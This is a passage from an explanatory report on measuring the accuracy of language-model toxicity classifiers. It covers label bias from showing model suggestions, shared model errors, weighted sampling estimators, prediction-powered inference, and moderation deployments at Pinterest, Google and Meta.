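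A significance test doesn't solve the problem. Hu and Tang tried accepting a rewrite only if it passed McNemar's test, and on question classification this lost much of the available improvement. The test's error rate is also valid only for a single new prompt on fresh comments. In the earlier example where a new prompt fixed 50 verdicts and broke 30, the p-value of 0.03 would be much weaker evidence if that prompt were the best of 50 prompts, or if the operator had used the same 1,000 comments in previous rounds.

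The winner's curse affects toxicity prompts too. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared a simple starting prompt with 36 alternatives on news comments. Automatic optimisers, including ProTeGi, wrote 25 of the alternatives, and the other 11 were one-line edits. The researchers measured accuracy on comments mentioning whichever of eight groups, such as women or Muslims, the classifier judged least accurately. The best of the 36 prompts raised this worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points. But by resampling the test comments, they estimated that the best of 36 would gain 2.7 points on average even if none were really better. Most of the prompts changed how readily the model flagged comments, but none significantly improved its overall accuracy, averaged over toxic and harmless comments.

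In a second toxicity test, covering six languages, one prompt improved accuracy by 6.1 points on Amharic, the language where the starting prompt was least accurate. Marchenko and Somov then gave the same prompt to two models from other developers. It did worse on Amharic than the starting prompt with both models, though the difference could be due to chance. This is another case of a prompt that helped one model but not its replacements.

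The simplest precaution is to choose the prompt on one set of comments and score it on another. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) checks leaderboards this way, picking the top model on a random half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh examples removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred examples. The second set also stops being independent once the operator uses its result to pick a different prompt.

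### Showing labellers the model's answer

Showing labellers the model's verdict and letting them correct it seems efficient. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels, using 410 crowdworkers. In the main task, crowdworkers identified themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 and vaccines in New York, choosing from 20 labels such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

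One group worked without help. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the answer form. Another group saw suggestions from a Llama model.

| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's average F1, with the majority's labels as correct | 0.47 | 0.79 |
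| Llama's average F1, with the majority's labels as correct | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Average seconds per excerpt (GPT-4 suggestions) | 54 | 66–79 |

The models' answers didn't change, so the rise in F1 came entirely from the change in human labels. The suggestions also changed what the labels implied about the conversations. People found four excerpts in which someone based a decision on data when they labelled without suggestions, and 19 when they had GPT-4's list.

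Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result, because people with suggestions failed simple comprehension checks no more often than those without. They felt more confident but weren't faster, although rating the suggestions took some of their time. Agreement between labellers doesn't guard against this effect. Without suggestions, 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five people, compared with 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. An operator could easily mistake this higher agreement for a sign of good labels.

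Some of the suggestions may have been right, so part of the increase could reflect better labels. The experiment has no independent set of correct answers to check this against. Schroeder and colleagues also chose an ambiguous task on purpose, and they say that experts might resist the suggestions more than crowdworkers. Toxicity labels on plain threats would probably change much less. Hard cases are more like the themes in the experiment, because a thoughtful person could accept either answer.

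The effect on a hard pool could be large. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of the pool, and labellers who see its answers accept half of the ones they would otherwise have rejected. Its measured accuracy rises to 90%, and the operator loses half of the corrections the pool should have provided. If the labellers saw the old prompt's answers, the labels will also favour the old prompt, so a real improvement may look like a loss.

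Hiding the classifier's verdicts from labellers may not be enough if they know it flagged every comment in the batch. Mixing in some comments it did not flag makes the verdicts harder to guess.

### Letting a related model supply the labels

If a model labels the test set, the classifier's score measures agreement between two models, which can be higher or lower than the classifier's accuracy. Model labels are tempting because they are cheap. Hakimi and colleagues paid about a hundredth as much for GPT-5.2's labels as for human ones.

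Suppose a classifier is scored by how often it agrees with a labelling model, and each is wrong on 10% of comments. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of comments and both are wrong on 1%, so the score is 82%, which understates the classifier's 90% accuracy. If both are wrong on the same 8%, the score is 96%, which overstates it. When the labels are yes or no, the score is too high whenever the classifier shares more than half of the labelling model's errors.

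Refinement makes this worse. In the second case, the models disagree on 4% of comments, and the labelling model is wrong on half of those. An operator who changed the classifier to match the labelling model on all of them would raise its score to 100%, but its true accuracy would stay at 90%.

Evidence from several tasks suggests that models share many errors. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's F1 was 0.62 when measured against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 when measured against the labels of people working alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, so labelling the test set with a new version of the classifier's own model is especially risky.

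Switching to a different kind of model may not make the evaluation much less circular. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at scoring texts against written criteria. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The researchers couldn't tell why, but possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading of the criteria and, on some texts, disagreement among the human raters.

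Models can also affect a test without supplying its labels. Hakimi and colleagues, for example, used model labels to help select the comments in their gold set, and people then labelled those comments.

### A bias that agreement scores hide

The largest of these comparisons of model and human labels on toxicity, *"You" Is Not Toxic*, shows how much a shared error can distort labels. It covers 1.25 million comments from news sites, each judged by several people who hadn't seen a model's answer. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, flagged 12% of the harmless comments that didn't contain "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those that contained four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

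Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". All seven language models in the study had this bias to some degree. Even when each model flagged only as many comments as people did, it flagged harmless comments with four or more words like "you" at least 3.3 times as often as harmless comments with none. If one of these models had labelled the comments used to test another, many of these false flags would probably have counted as correct.

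The bias matters for research as well as moderation, because people say "you" more often deep in an exchange of replies. The table shows how this changed three findings about online arguments.

| | Human labels | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of toxic comments with each level of reply | −0.12 points | +0.93 points |
| Change in a thread's toxic share when its length doubles | +0.15 points | +1.93 points |
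| Likelihood that a reply is toxic if the comment above it is toxic, compared with if it isn't | 2.39 times | 1.80 times |

Discussions become more toxic as replies go deeper when Haiku rates them, but slightly less toxic according to the human labels. Toxic comments tend to attract toxic replies by either measure, but the strength of this tendency differs. Haiku also reversed the order of 16 of the 74 pairs of news sites that differed clearly in toxicity according to the human labels.

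To test whether the word itself was responsible, the researchers replaced "you" with third-person words in a 5% sample. This removed about two-thirds of Haiku's distortion of the trend with reply depth. Subtle rudeness that the raters missed is unlikely to explain the bias, because among comments in which no rater had found anything toxic or insulting, Haiku still flagged 8% of those without "you" and 43% of those with four or more. The study covers only English, and the only commercial models it tested were Claude models. Haiku had the same bias on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in conversations with chatbots.

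An overall agreement score can't reveal such a bias because it doesn't show which comments the model got wrong. When each model flagged as many comments as people did, Haiku agreed with the human labels more than Gemma did, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26. Yet toxicity rose with reply depth in Haiku's labels, while it fell in both Gemma's and the human labels.

Refining the prompt increased Haiku's distortion of the depth trend. Adding eight labelled examples increased it by about a quarter, even though kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.27. Adding an instruction that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, the correction an operator would most naturally try, increased it by about a fifth.

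## How can the true error rate be measured when the labelled comments were chosen for being hard?

Labels from a hard pool can't by themselves give the classifier's error rate on the whole forum. They can contribute to an estimate if the operator picked comments at random and knows how likely each one was to be picked.

### Weighting each group by its share of traffic

Suppose hard cases make up 3% of a forum's comments. People label 300 randomly chosen hard cases and 300 randomly chosen comments from the rest.

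| | Share of traffic | Labels | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 3% | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Other comments | 97% | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| All labels pooled | | 600 | 96 | 16% |

The pooled figure of 16% is far too high because half the labels come from 3% of the traffic. To correct this, the operator weights each group (statisticians call it a stratum) by its share of traffic:

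0.03 × 30% + 0.97 × 2% = 2.8%

The standard error combines the uncertainty of the two groups in a similar way:

√(0.03² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 300 + 0.97² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 300) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points

The true error rate is probably between 1.3% and 4.4%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the ordinary comments, where people found only six errors. A random sample of 600 comments would have had a slightly smaller standard error, 0.7 points. The best split, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its share of traffic times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate. That would be about 55 labels for the hard cases and 545 for the rest, with a standard error of 0.6 points.

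The calculation works only if the operator knows each group's share of traffic. A rule such as "the verdict changed in five runs" makes that share easy to estimate, because software can apply the rule to a large sample of comments without human labels. Comments that users appealed or moderators picked by hand are not a random sample of hard cases, so they can form a separate group, weighted only by the number of comments it contains.

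### Measuring the difference between two prompts

The same idea reduces the labelling needed to find out which of two prompts is better. As in McNemar's test, only the comments on which the prompts disagree matter, so people need to label only those.

Suppose an old and a new prompt disagree on 3,000 of 100,000 comments. People label a random sample of 300 of these without seeing the prompts' verdicts, and agree with the new prompt on 180 and the old one on 120. The new prompt's lead is 60 out of 300, or 20% of the disagreements, which is 0.6% of all comments, with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. Getting the same precision from a random sample of all comments would take about 10,000 labels. The comparison doesn't measure either prompt's error rate, because it leaves out comments that both prompts get wrong.

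### When every comment has its own chance of selection

Some selection methods give each comment a different probability of being labelled. The general formula, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, divides each error by the probability of selecting that comment:

error rate = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (1 ÷ π) over all the errors found

Here N is the number of comments on the forum and π is a comment's probability of being selected for labelling. If the forum in the first example has 100,000 comments, the operator labelled 300 of 3,000 hard cases, so each error found among them counts as 10. Each error found among the other 97,000 comments counts as about 323. The estimated total is 90 × 10 + 6 × 323, or about 2,840 errors, which again gives an error rate of 2.8%.

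Every comment must have some chance of being selected for labelling. If the operator always labels the 300 comments with the least certain verdicts, the others have no chance of selection, and the operator cannot estimate how many of their verdicts are wrong by weighting the labelled comments.

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) reduce the number of labels needed to test a model. They point out that testing a model on the examples it is least sure about will probably overstate its errors, particularly if the model is overconfident. Their method instead selects examples at random, with a higher probability for those on which a second model, the surrogate, predicts a larger error, and uses weights to correct for the unequal probabilities. If the probabilities were exactly proportional to the errors, every label would give the correct estimate, but real surrogates only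 approximate this.

Because the method picks examples one at a time and never picks the same one twice, it needs a slightly different weight. For the m-th of M labels, the weight is

1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × (1 ÷ [(N − m + 1) × q] − 1)

where q is the probability of picking that example at that step. If all the remaining examples are equally likely, the weight is 1, as in an ordinary random sample.

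Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tried this on text-classification tasks, including finding hate speech in sentences from a white-supremacist forum. The surrogate was a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt. The researchers estimated average loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than a simple error rate does. Across four of the tasks, including hate speech, the method typically reduced the error of these estimates by 32% compared with random sampling.

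The method failed on one set of film reviews because many labels were wrong. About three-quarters of the 45 reviews with the highest loss were mislabelled. Wrong labels are a particular risk with hard comments. If the surrogate assigns a high probability to a verdict being right, the comment has a low chance of selection, so a wrong label on it gets a large weight.

Large weights can also cancel out the benefit. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that weighting individual examples was no better than random sampling when models wrote out answers to exam and image questions. The surrogate's uncertainty was often low on questions where the tested model's was high, and the resulting weights dominated the estimate. Dividing the questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers varied gave the same precision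 as random sampling with 23% fewer labels on average. A few broad groups are therefore a safer choice for an operator who doesn't know how good the surrogate is.

### Why recall is expensive to measure

Recall depends only on toxic comments, which are rare. If 2% of comments are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 toxic ones. With a recall of 90%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20) = 0.13, or 13 percentage points

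The operator couldn't tell a recall of 80% from one of 95%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would mean labelling about 19,000 random comments, which would cost about $1,600 at the price Hakimi and colleagues paid for one label per comment. The other error measures are much cheaper to estimate. The same 1,000 comments would give the false positive rate to within about 1.4 points, and labelling 300 flagged comments would give precision to within 5 points.

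Sampling by the model's score can reduce the number of labels needed to measure recall. If toxic comments that the classifier missed tend to score just below the cut-off, people can label many comments there and fewer with very low scores. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which concerns finding rare topics in interview notes, labelling 60 texts from each of ten groups reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a larger gain from making the selection probability rise with the score, with a mean squared error 8 to 12 times lower than with random sampling. Simply dividing the examples into groups gave no improvement in the same tests.

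The benefit depends on how the classifier scored the missed comments. The forum described earlier has 100,000 comments, and its classifier misses 200 of the 2,000 toxic ones. The table gives approximate margins of error for recall if people label 100 flagged comments, 500 of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged comments, and 400 of the other 88,300 unflagged comments.

| Sample of 1,000 comments | Margin of error |
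|---|---|
| By score, 195 of the 200 misses among the 5,000 | 5.5 points |
| By score, 150 of the 200 misses among the 5,000 | 10 points |
| By score, misses unrelated to score | 18 points |
| Random | 13 points |

Sampling by score fails when the classifier gives very low scores to toxic comments, such as those containing a new coded insult. Each comment labelled toxic among the 400 with low scores counts as 221 comments, so one can lower the estimated recall by about nine points. If none of the 400 is labelled toxic, that is weak evidence that the classifier gave no toxic comments low scores.

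Inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because people supply the labels and the weights correct for the selection. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this argument to support its proposal that platforms sample by score when reporting recall under European Union law. The operator can therefore use a flawed classifier's scores to choose comments to test that classifier, as long as every comment has a known chance of selection.

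### Correcting a flag rate for known errors

An operator may also want to know how much of the forum's traffic is toxic. The share of comments that the classifier flags is a biased answer, but the operator can correct it if the classifier's error rates are known. Let θ be the share of comments that are toxic, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The classifier flags a share r of the toxic comments and a share f of the harmless ones, so the total share it flags is

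p = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) ÷ (r − f)

The classifier flags 6.7% of the forum's comments. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%, so the corrected share of toxic comments is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978 for medical screening tests.

When toxicity is rare, the estimated share of toxic comments depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the false positive rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same flag rate would imply that 3.1% of comments are toxic. At 6% it would imply 0.8%, and at 7% the estimate would be negative. Labelling 300 harmless comments gives the false positive rate only to within about 2.5 percentage points, which is far too imprecise. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected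 figures fell below zero when one of the error rates came from only three labels.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compare this correction with having people label a random sample. Even with unlimited model labels, the correction is more precise only when the model is accurate enough for the task. By their formula, the forum would need about 3.4 times as many human labels with the correction as without it for the same precision. None of the seven models they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough either, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

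The correction still works if the share of toxic comments changes, provided the classifier's error rates stay the same, so the operator can measure recall on a random sample of toxic comments from last month and use it this month. But error rates from a hard pool don't apply to ordinary traffic. If the classifier wrongly flags 30% of the harmless comments in the pool, putting that figure into the formula gives a toxic share of −39%.

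### Prediction-powered inference

A language model can also help to measure the classifier's error rate. Suppose the operator has a stronger model, the judge, mark each of the classifier's verdicts as right or wrong. The judge makes mistakes too, so people check a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of label like this:

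estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the small set

Suppose the judge marks 6.0% of the classifier's 100,000 verdicts as wrong. In a random sample of 1,000, it marks 6.6% as wrong, and people mark 5.8%. The judge overstates the error rate by 0.8 points in the sample, so the estimate is 6.0 − 0.8 = 5.2%. The human labels alone would give 5.8%. The combined estimate is lower because the judge's labels suggest that the sample happened to have a higher error rate than the full set.

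The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ n + variance of the judge's labels ÷ N)

where n is the number of comments with human labels and N is the size of the large set. If the judge catches 80% of the classifier's errors and wrongly marks 2% of its correct verdicts, the margin is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the human labels alone.

A poor judge can make the estimate worse. Suppose the operator uses the forum's own classifier to estimate the share of toxic comments. It makes more false flags than there are toxic comments, so the differences vary a lot. With 1,000 human labels, the margin is 1.4 points, compared with 0.9 for the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem by adding a weight λ:

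estimate = human average on the small set + λ × (model's average on the large set − model's average on the small set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves the model out. The method uses the data to find the λ that makes the estimate most precise. On the forum, that value is about 0.27, which reduces the margin to 0.8 points.

Prediction-powered inference can use an inaccurate or biased model, but its basic form makes two assumptions. The small labelled set must come from the same distribution as the large one, which rules out an unweighted hard pool. The model must also be independent of the labelled comments. If the operator has used those comments to improve the judge's prompt, the judge will make fewer mistakes on them than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

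### Setting limits on the judge's errors

With few human labels, it is hard to tell how reliable the judge is. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the human labels to limit the judge's possible error rates. Within those limits, their method estimates three numbers together: the classifier's error rate, the share of its errors that the judge catches, and the share of its correct verdicts that the judge wrongly marks as errors. It picks the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable.

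Suppose people find 20 errors and the judge catches 16 of them. The method then restricts its estimate of the share of errors the judge catches to between about 67% and 87%. This range is a 75% credible interval, which means the true share has a 75% chance of being inside it if all values were equally likely beforehand. The interval narrows with more labels.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of toxic comments, using a very small Qwen model as the classifier and a larger Llama model as the judge. The mean squared error of the estimated error rate was up to 9% lower than with *PPI++* and a similar method. A version that divides comments into three groups by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 23%. These gains are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 30% more human labels, so the method reduces the number of labels needed but can't replace them.

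The limits reduce random variation but add some bias. The paper's theory covers only fixed values for the judge's error rates. If those values are slightly wrong, collecting more labels does not remove the bias, and with enough labels a method without the limits does better. When the classifier makes few errors, the most important value to get right is the share of correct verdicts that the judge marks as wrong. The experiment also used a weak classifier. A good one makes fewer errors, so a small human-labelled sample may contain too few errors to show what share of them the judge catches.

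### Pinterest's measurement system

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest combines sampling by score with labels from language models. The system has run daily for over a year and covers several kinds of prohibited content. It estimates the share of views that go to violating posts, so each violating post counts in proportion to its views.

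Every day, the system draws a random sample in which each post's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's enforcement models. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sample using a written policy, and the system divides by the selection probabilities to estimate the share for the whole platform. In three policy areas, samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone.

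Dobi and colleagues also used a simulation to test what happens when the risk score has too much influence. Including the score in the formula narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, even though a fifth of the sampled posts were now violations. A few posts then had such large weights that 10,000 labels were only as informative as about 100. When they made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased, but the interval widened by up to 63%.

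The weights correct for how the system selects posts, but not for the language model's labelling mistakes. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts, a false positive rate of 0.1% almost doubles the measured share. Pinterest therefore has people check a random subsample of the labelled posts, drawn with the same known probabilities. It normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. To estimate a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 15,000 randomly chosen harmless posts.

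In tests against labels from policy experts, a majority vote of three language models scored 0.6 to 1.8 F1 points below a single trained reviewer, while a majority vote of three reviewers scored about 3 points above the single reviewer. Pinterest keeps the actual shares of violating content confidential, so outsiders can't check the accuracy of the system's estimates. The system's users also look for changes more than exact levels, and a constant labelling bias distorts trends less than levels.

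### A protocol for the test set

A forum with far fewer comments than Pinterest can use a simpler procedure:

1. Draw a random sample from recent traffic before looking at any verdicts, and keep it separate from the comments used for refinement.
2. Have at least three people label each comment from the current guideline, without seeing the classifier's verdict or knowing how the comment was selected.
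3. Store the labels where nobody who edits the prompt can see them.
4. Choose between prompts using other comments, such as a fresh sample of those on which the prompts disagree.
5. Run the test only on a prompt that is ready to deploy, and record the date, prompt, model and result each time.
6. Replace the sample on a fixed schedule, for example every three months, and also after a major change to the guideline.

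The sample size depends on the precision the operator needs. Estimating an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,900 comments. At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid, three labels per comment would cost about $460. This sample would contain only about 38 toxic comments, so an operator who also needs a good estimate of recall should add comments sampled by score and record their selection probabilities.

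The operator should use the test sample rarely, to avoid the winner's curse. If the classifier fails and the operator reads the errors to find out why, that sample becomes development data. Its comments can go into the hard pool or the regression set, and the next prompt needs a new test sample.

A fixed schedule stops the operator from replacing the sample only after a disappointing result. When a new sample arrives, running the current prompt on both the old and new samples can help reveal changes in users' language or the labellers' standards. But with 1,900 comments in each sample, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so a rise in the measured error rate from 5% to 6% could easily be due to chance.

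## What has happened where platforms moderate with language models?

The delivery company DoorDash handles millions of chat messages a day, and relying on language models alone was expensive. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes the replacement system, in which fast in-house models deal with the obvious cases and a language model scores the less clear ones on several scales. Staff can change the workflow without writing code and test changes on past messages. Pereira says the new design has reduced safety incidents and delays, though a fall in incidents doesn't show how many harmless messages the system blocks.

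In a system like this, correcting the prompt affects only the messages that reach the language model, so it can't help catch threats that the fast models wrongly clear. A random sample for finding such errors has to come from all the messages, including those the fast models cleared.

### Where people fit in

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, describe five ways for Google to combine a language model with its human raters:

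- The model removes clearly harmless content from the raters' queue.
- The model escalates clear violations without waiting for a rater.
- The model decides every case.
- The model and a rater judge the same content, and more raters look at it if the two disagree.
- The model highlights relevant passages, and the rater decides.

Platforms can use raters' verdicts to train and test cheaper classifiers, as OpenAI did for its 2022 classifier. They can also put the verdicts straight into the language model's prompt. In most of Google's tests, the best prompt included five comments that raters had already judged and that software had picked for their similarity to the new comment. Raters also decide appeals, and Thomas and colleagues advise against sending an appeal back to the model that made the original decision.

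### Google's tests with human raters

The researchers used PaLM 2, a Google model that is now very old, and 50,000 English comments. Raters had labelled 10,000 comments as harmless and 10,000 each as hate speech, harassment, violent extremism and election misinformation. The table shows the results for the two categories closest to toxicity.

| | Hate speech | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that matched the raters' | 91% | 90% |
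| Harmless comments removed from the queue if raters still see 95% of violations | 87% | 85% |
| Harmless comments removed from the queue if raters still see 99% of violations | 75% | 71% |
| Violations escalated automatically at a precision of 95% | 61% | 49% |

No cut-off gave a precision of 99% for either category. Half the comments in each test were violations, so precision would be lower on real traffic. In a queue of user reports that Google later used for a live trial, about 90% of the content was harmless. At the same error rates, a precision of 95% for hate speech would fall to about 69% in that queue.

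The model and the raters disagreed on 7.4% of verdicts. The researchers reviewed 100 disagreements in each category. For hate speech, they sided with the model in 49% of cases and with the raters in 43%, and the rest lacked context. The researchers weren't trained raters, but the result fits the earlier calculation that when a classifier is as accurate as the labels, about half of its apparent mistakes are labelling errors.

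Wrong labels in the prompt also lowered accuracy. When the researchers reversed the label on one of the five retrieved examples, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.9% on hate speech and from 90.1% to 86.8% on harassment. An operator who retrieves examples from a pool of hard cases should therefore check the labels first, since one wrong label can affect the verdicts on many similar comments.

The live trial covered more than 20 policies. Long policies had made the model less accurate, so the researchers shortened the rules and deliberately made them too broad. For example, they suggest that a rule against dehumanising people because of their race could become a rule against mentioning anyone's race. Raters would correct the false flags. Over 30 days, the model classified 2,700 reported items without affecting what happened to them. Using its classifications could have cut the raters' queue by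 41.5% while sending them 95.1% of violations.

That would have removed about 1,120 items from the queue, including roughly 13 violations that users had reported and no rater would have seen. One in 86 is a low error rate, but refining the classifier depends on finding mistakes like those 13. Google could find some of them by having raters check a random sample of the removed items.

In a second trial, the model highlighted words for raters who had volunteered. Compared with the previous two weeks, their recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, and they took about as long. The trial had no control group, so something else that changed between the two periods could explain the gains. The paper doesn't say whether the people who checked the raters' work saw the highlights. If they did, the model may have influenced both sets of judgements, much as GPT-4's suggestions influenced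 crowdworkers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

### Meta's shift to language models

Meta began with the first of Google's five arrangements. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that in early 2025 Meta was using language models to take posts out of the review queue when it was sure they broke no rules.

Meta (2026) announced a much larger change on 19 March 2026. Over the next few years, it would use more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, including on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages. In early tests, the systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human review teams did, with over 60% fewer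 mistakes. Meta's other examples concerned scams, impersonation and stolen accounts. It gave none for hate speech or harassment, where the right decision more often depends on tone and context.

In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and that the company planned to raise this to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Some employees said the rollout was too fast and the measures of performance inadequate, which Meta denied. One insider, quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, said the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts.

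In November, more employees described the results to the Guardian, and Dupré (2026) summarises their account in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the systems missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that teams were badly understaffed and some had disappeared entirely, so users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations, and that users could appeal.

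### Why both accounts could be true

Meta's figures are averages, and an average can improve while some users get worse decisions. Suppose human reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases in every language, while an AI system is wrong in 7.5% of cases in the languages it handles best and 13.5% in the others. If the languages it handles best make up 80% of cases, its overall error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the reviewers', but speakers of the other languages see 35% more mistakes.

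The number of wrong removals can also rise while the error rate falls. If reviewers wrongly remove 100 of every 1,000 posts they take down, a system with 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly remove 87. If that system took down 3,000 posts instead, it would wrongly remove 261, and the employees who handle complaints would see more of them.

It also matters who decided what counted as a mistake. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying that system. That is a sensible standard, but the test sets aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether those reviewers saw the AI's verdict first, how Meta chose the posts, or how many were in each language. It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The Financial Times reported the same 13% and 10% in June, when Meta had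 recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Such a switch can reverse many correct verdicts, as Ma and colleagues found with OpenAI's older models.

The employees' accounts have different weaknesses. The employees are anonymous, their colleagues have been losing jobs to the systems they criticise, and they probably hear mostly about decisions that went wrong. Their accounts are good evidence that serious mistakes happen and are hard to correct, but they can't show that mistakes are more common than they were under human reviewers, who also struggled with sarcasm and unfamiliar languages.

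Meta's regular transparency reports don't answer the question either. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) came out on the day of the March announcement, and its enforcement figures cover the second half of 2025. A useful comparison would give error rates for human reviewers and AI on the same random posts, separately for each language and policy, and would check both against labels from people who hadn't seen either's decisions.

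### What fewer reviewers mean for the loop

The number of people who still check Meta's decisions is unclear. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta laid off 10% of its workforce in May 2026 and dropped plans for a second round. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* says the cuts included people on integrity teams, which deal with harmful content. Covalen, a contractor that moderates for Meta in Dublin, began consultations on up to 720 redundancies, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Covalen layoffs hit hundreds as Meta shifts to AI moderation*. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that in February Meta ended a contract in Kenya that had employed more than 1,000 people to label data.

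Job cuts at one contractor don't always mean less review. When another contractor cut 2,000 jobs in Barcelona in 2025, Meta said it had moved the work elsewhere, according to Fidelity's *Meta's content moderation contractor to cut 2,000 jobs in Barcelona*. But this time Meta has said it wants AI to take over work that people do.

A platform with fewer reviewers gets fewer labels. This matters most for errors that the classifier makes every time, since split votes can't reveal them. On the forum described earlier, the classifier made such errors on 1,530 of 100,000 comments. A random sample of 200 comments has a 59% chance of including at least three of these, which might be enough for someone to notice a pattern. If staff cuts reduce the sample to 50, the chance falls to 4%.

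Repeating the earlier test of 1,900 comments in each of 80 languages would take 152,000 comments, and 456,000 labels if three people label each comment. A platform that cuts its reviewers in a small language may lose the only people who could spot the AI's mistakes in it.

Appeals can fill part of the gap, but only if a person reviews them. Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. For removed posts, it says only that the user can appeal. If a model handles the appeal, it may well repeat its first mistake with the same confidence. If the company later trains a new model on those appeal decisions, as it reportedly did with decisions made by people, the new model will learn the old one's errors as if they were corrections.

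Appeal statistics also become harder to interpret. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, the amount of content restored on appeal fell in early 2025 after the company changed its enforcement to make fewer mistakes. But Meta was also removing less content, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. The number of restored posts would also fall if users gave up on appealing or if nobody reviewed their appeals.

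A platform can employ fewer reviewers without weakening the human feedback that improves its model. Routine moderation is an inefficient way to collect labels, since many decisions are easy and only one person may look at each. If a model takes over the easy cases, a smaller team could spend its time on random samples, appeals and disputed posts, and would have to read less abuse. Pinterest, for example, has people check a random sample of its language model's labels. Meta says its experts will still evaluate its systems and monitor their accuracy. Whether these checks are enough depends on how many decisions people review in each language and whether they include posts the model labelled with high confidence.

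### The Oversight Board's inquiry

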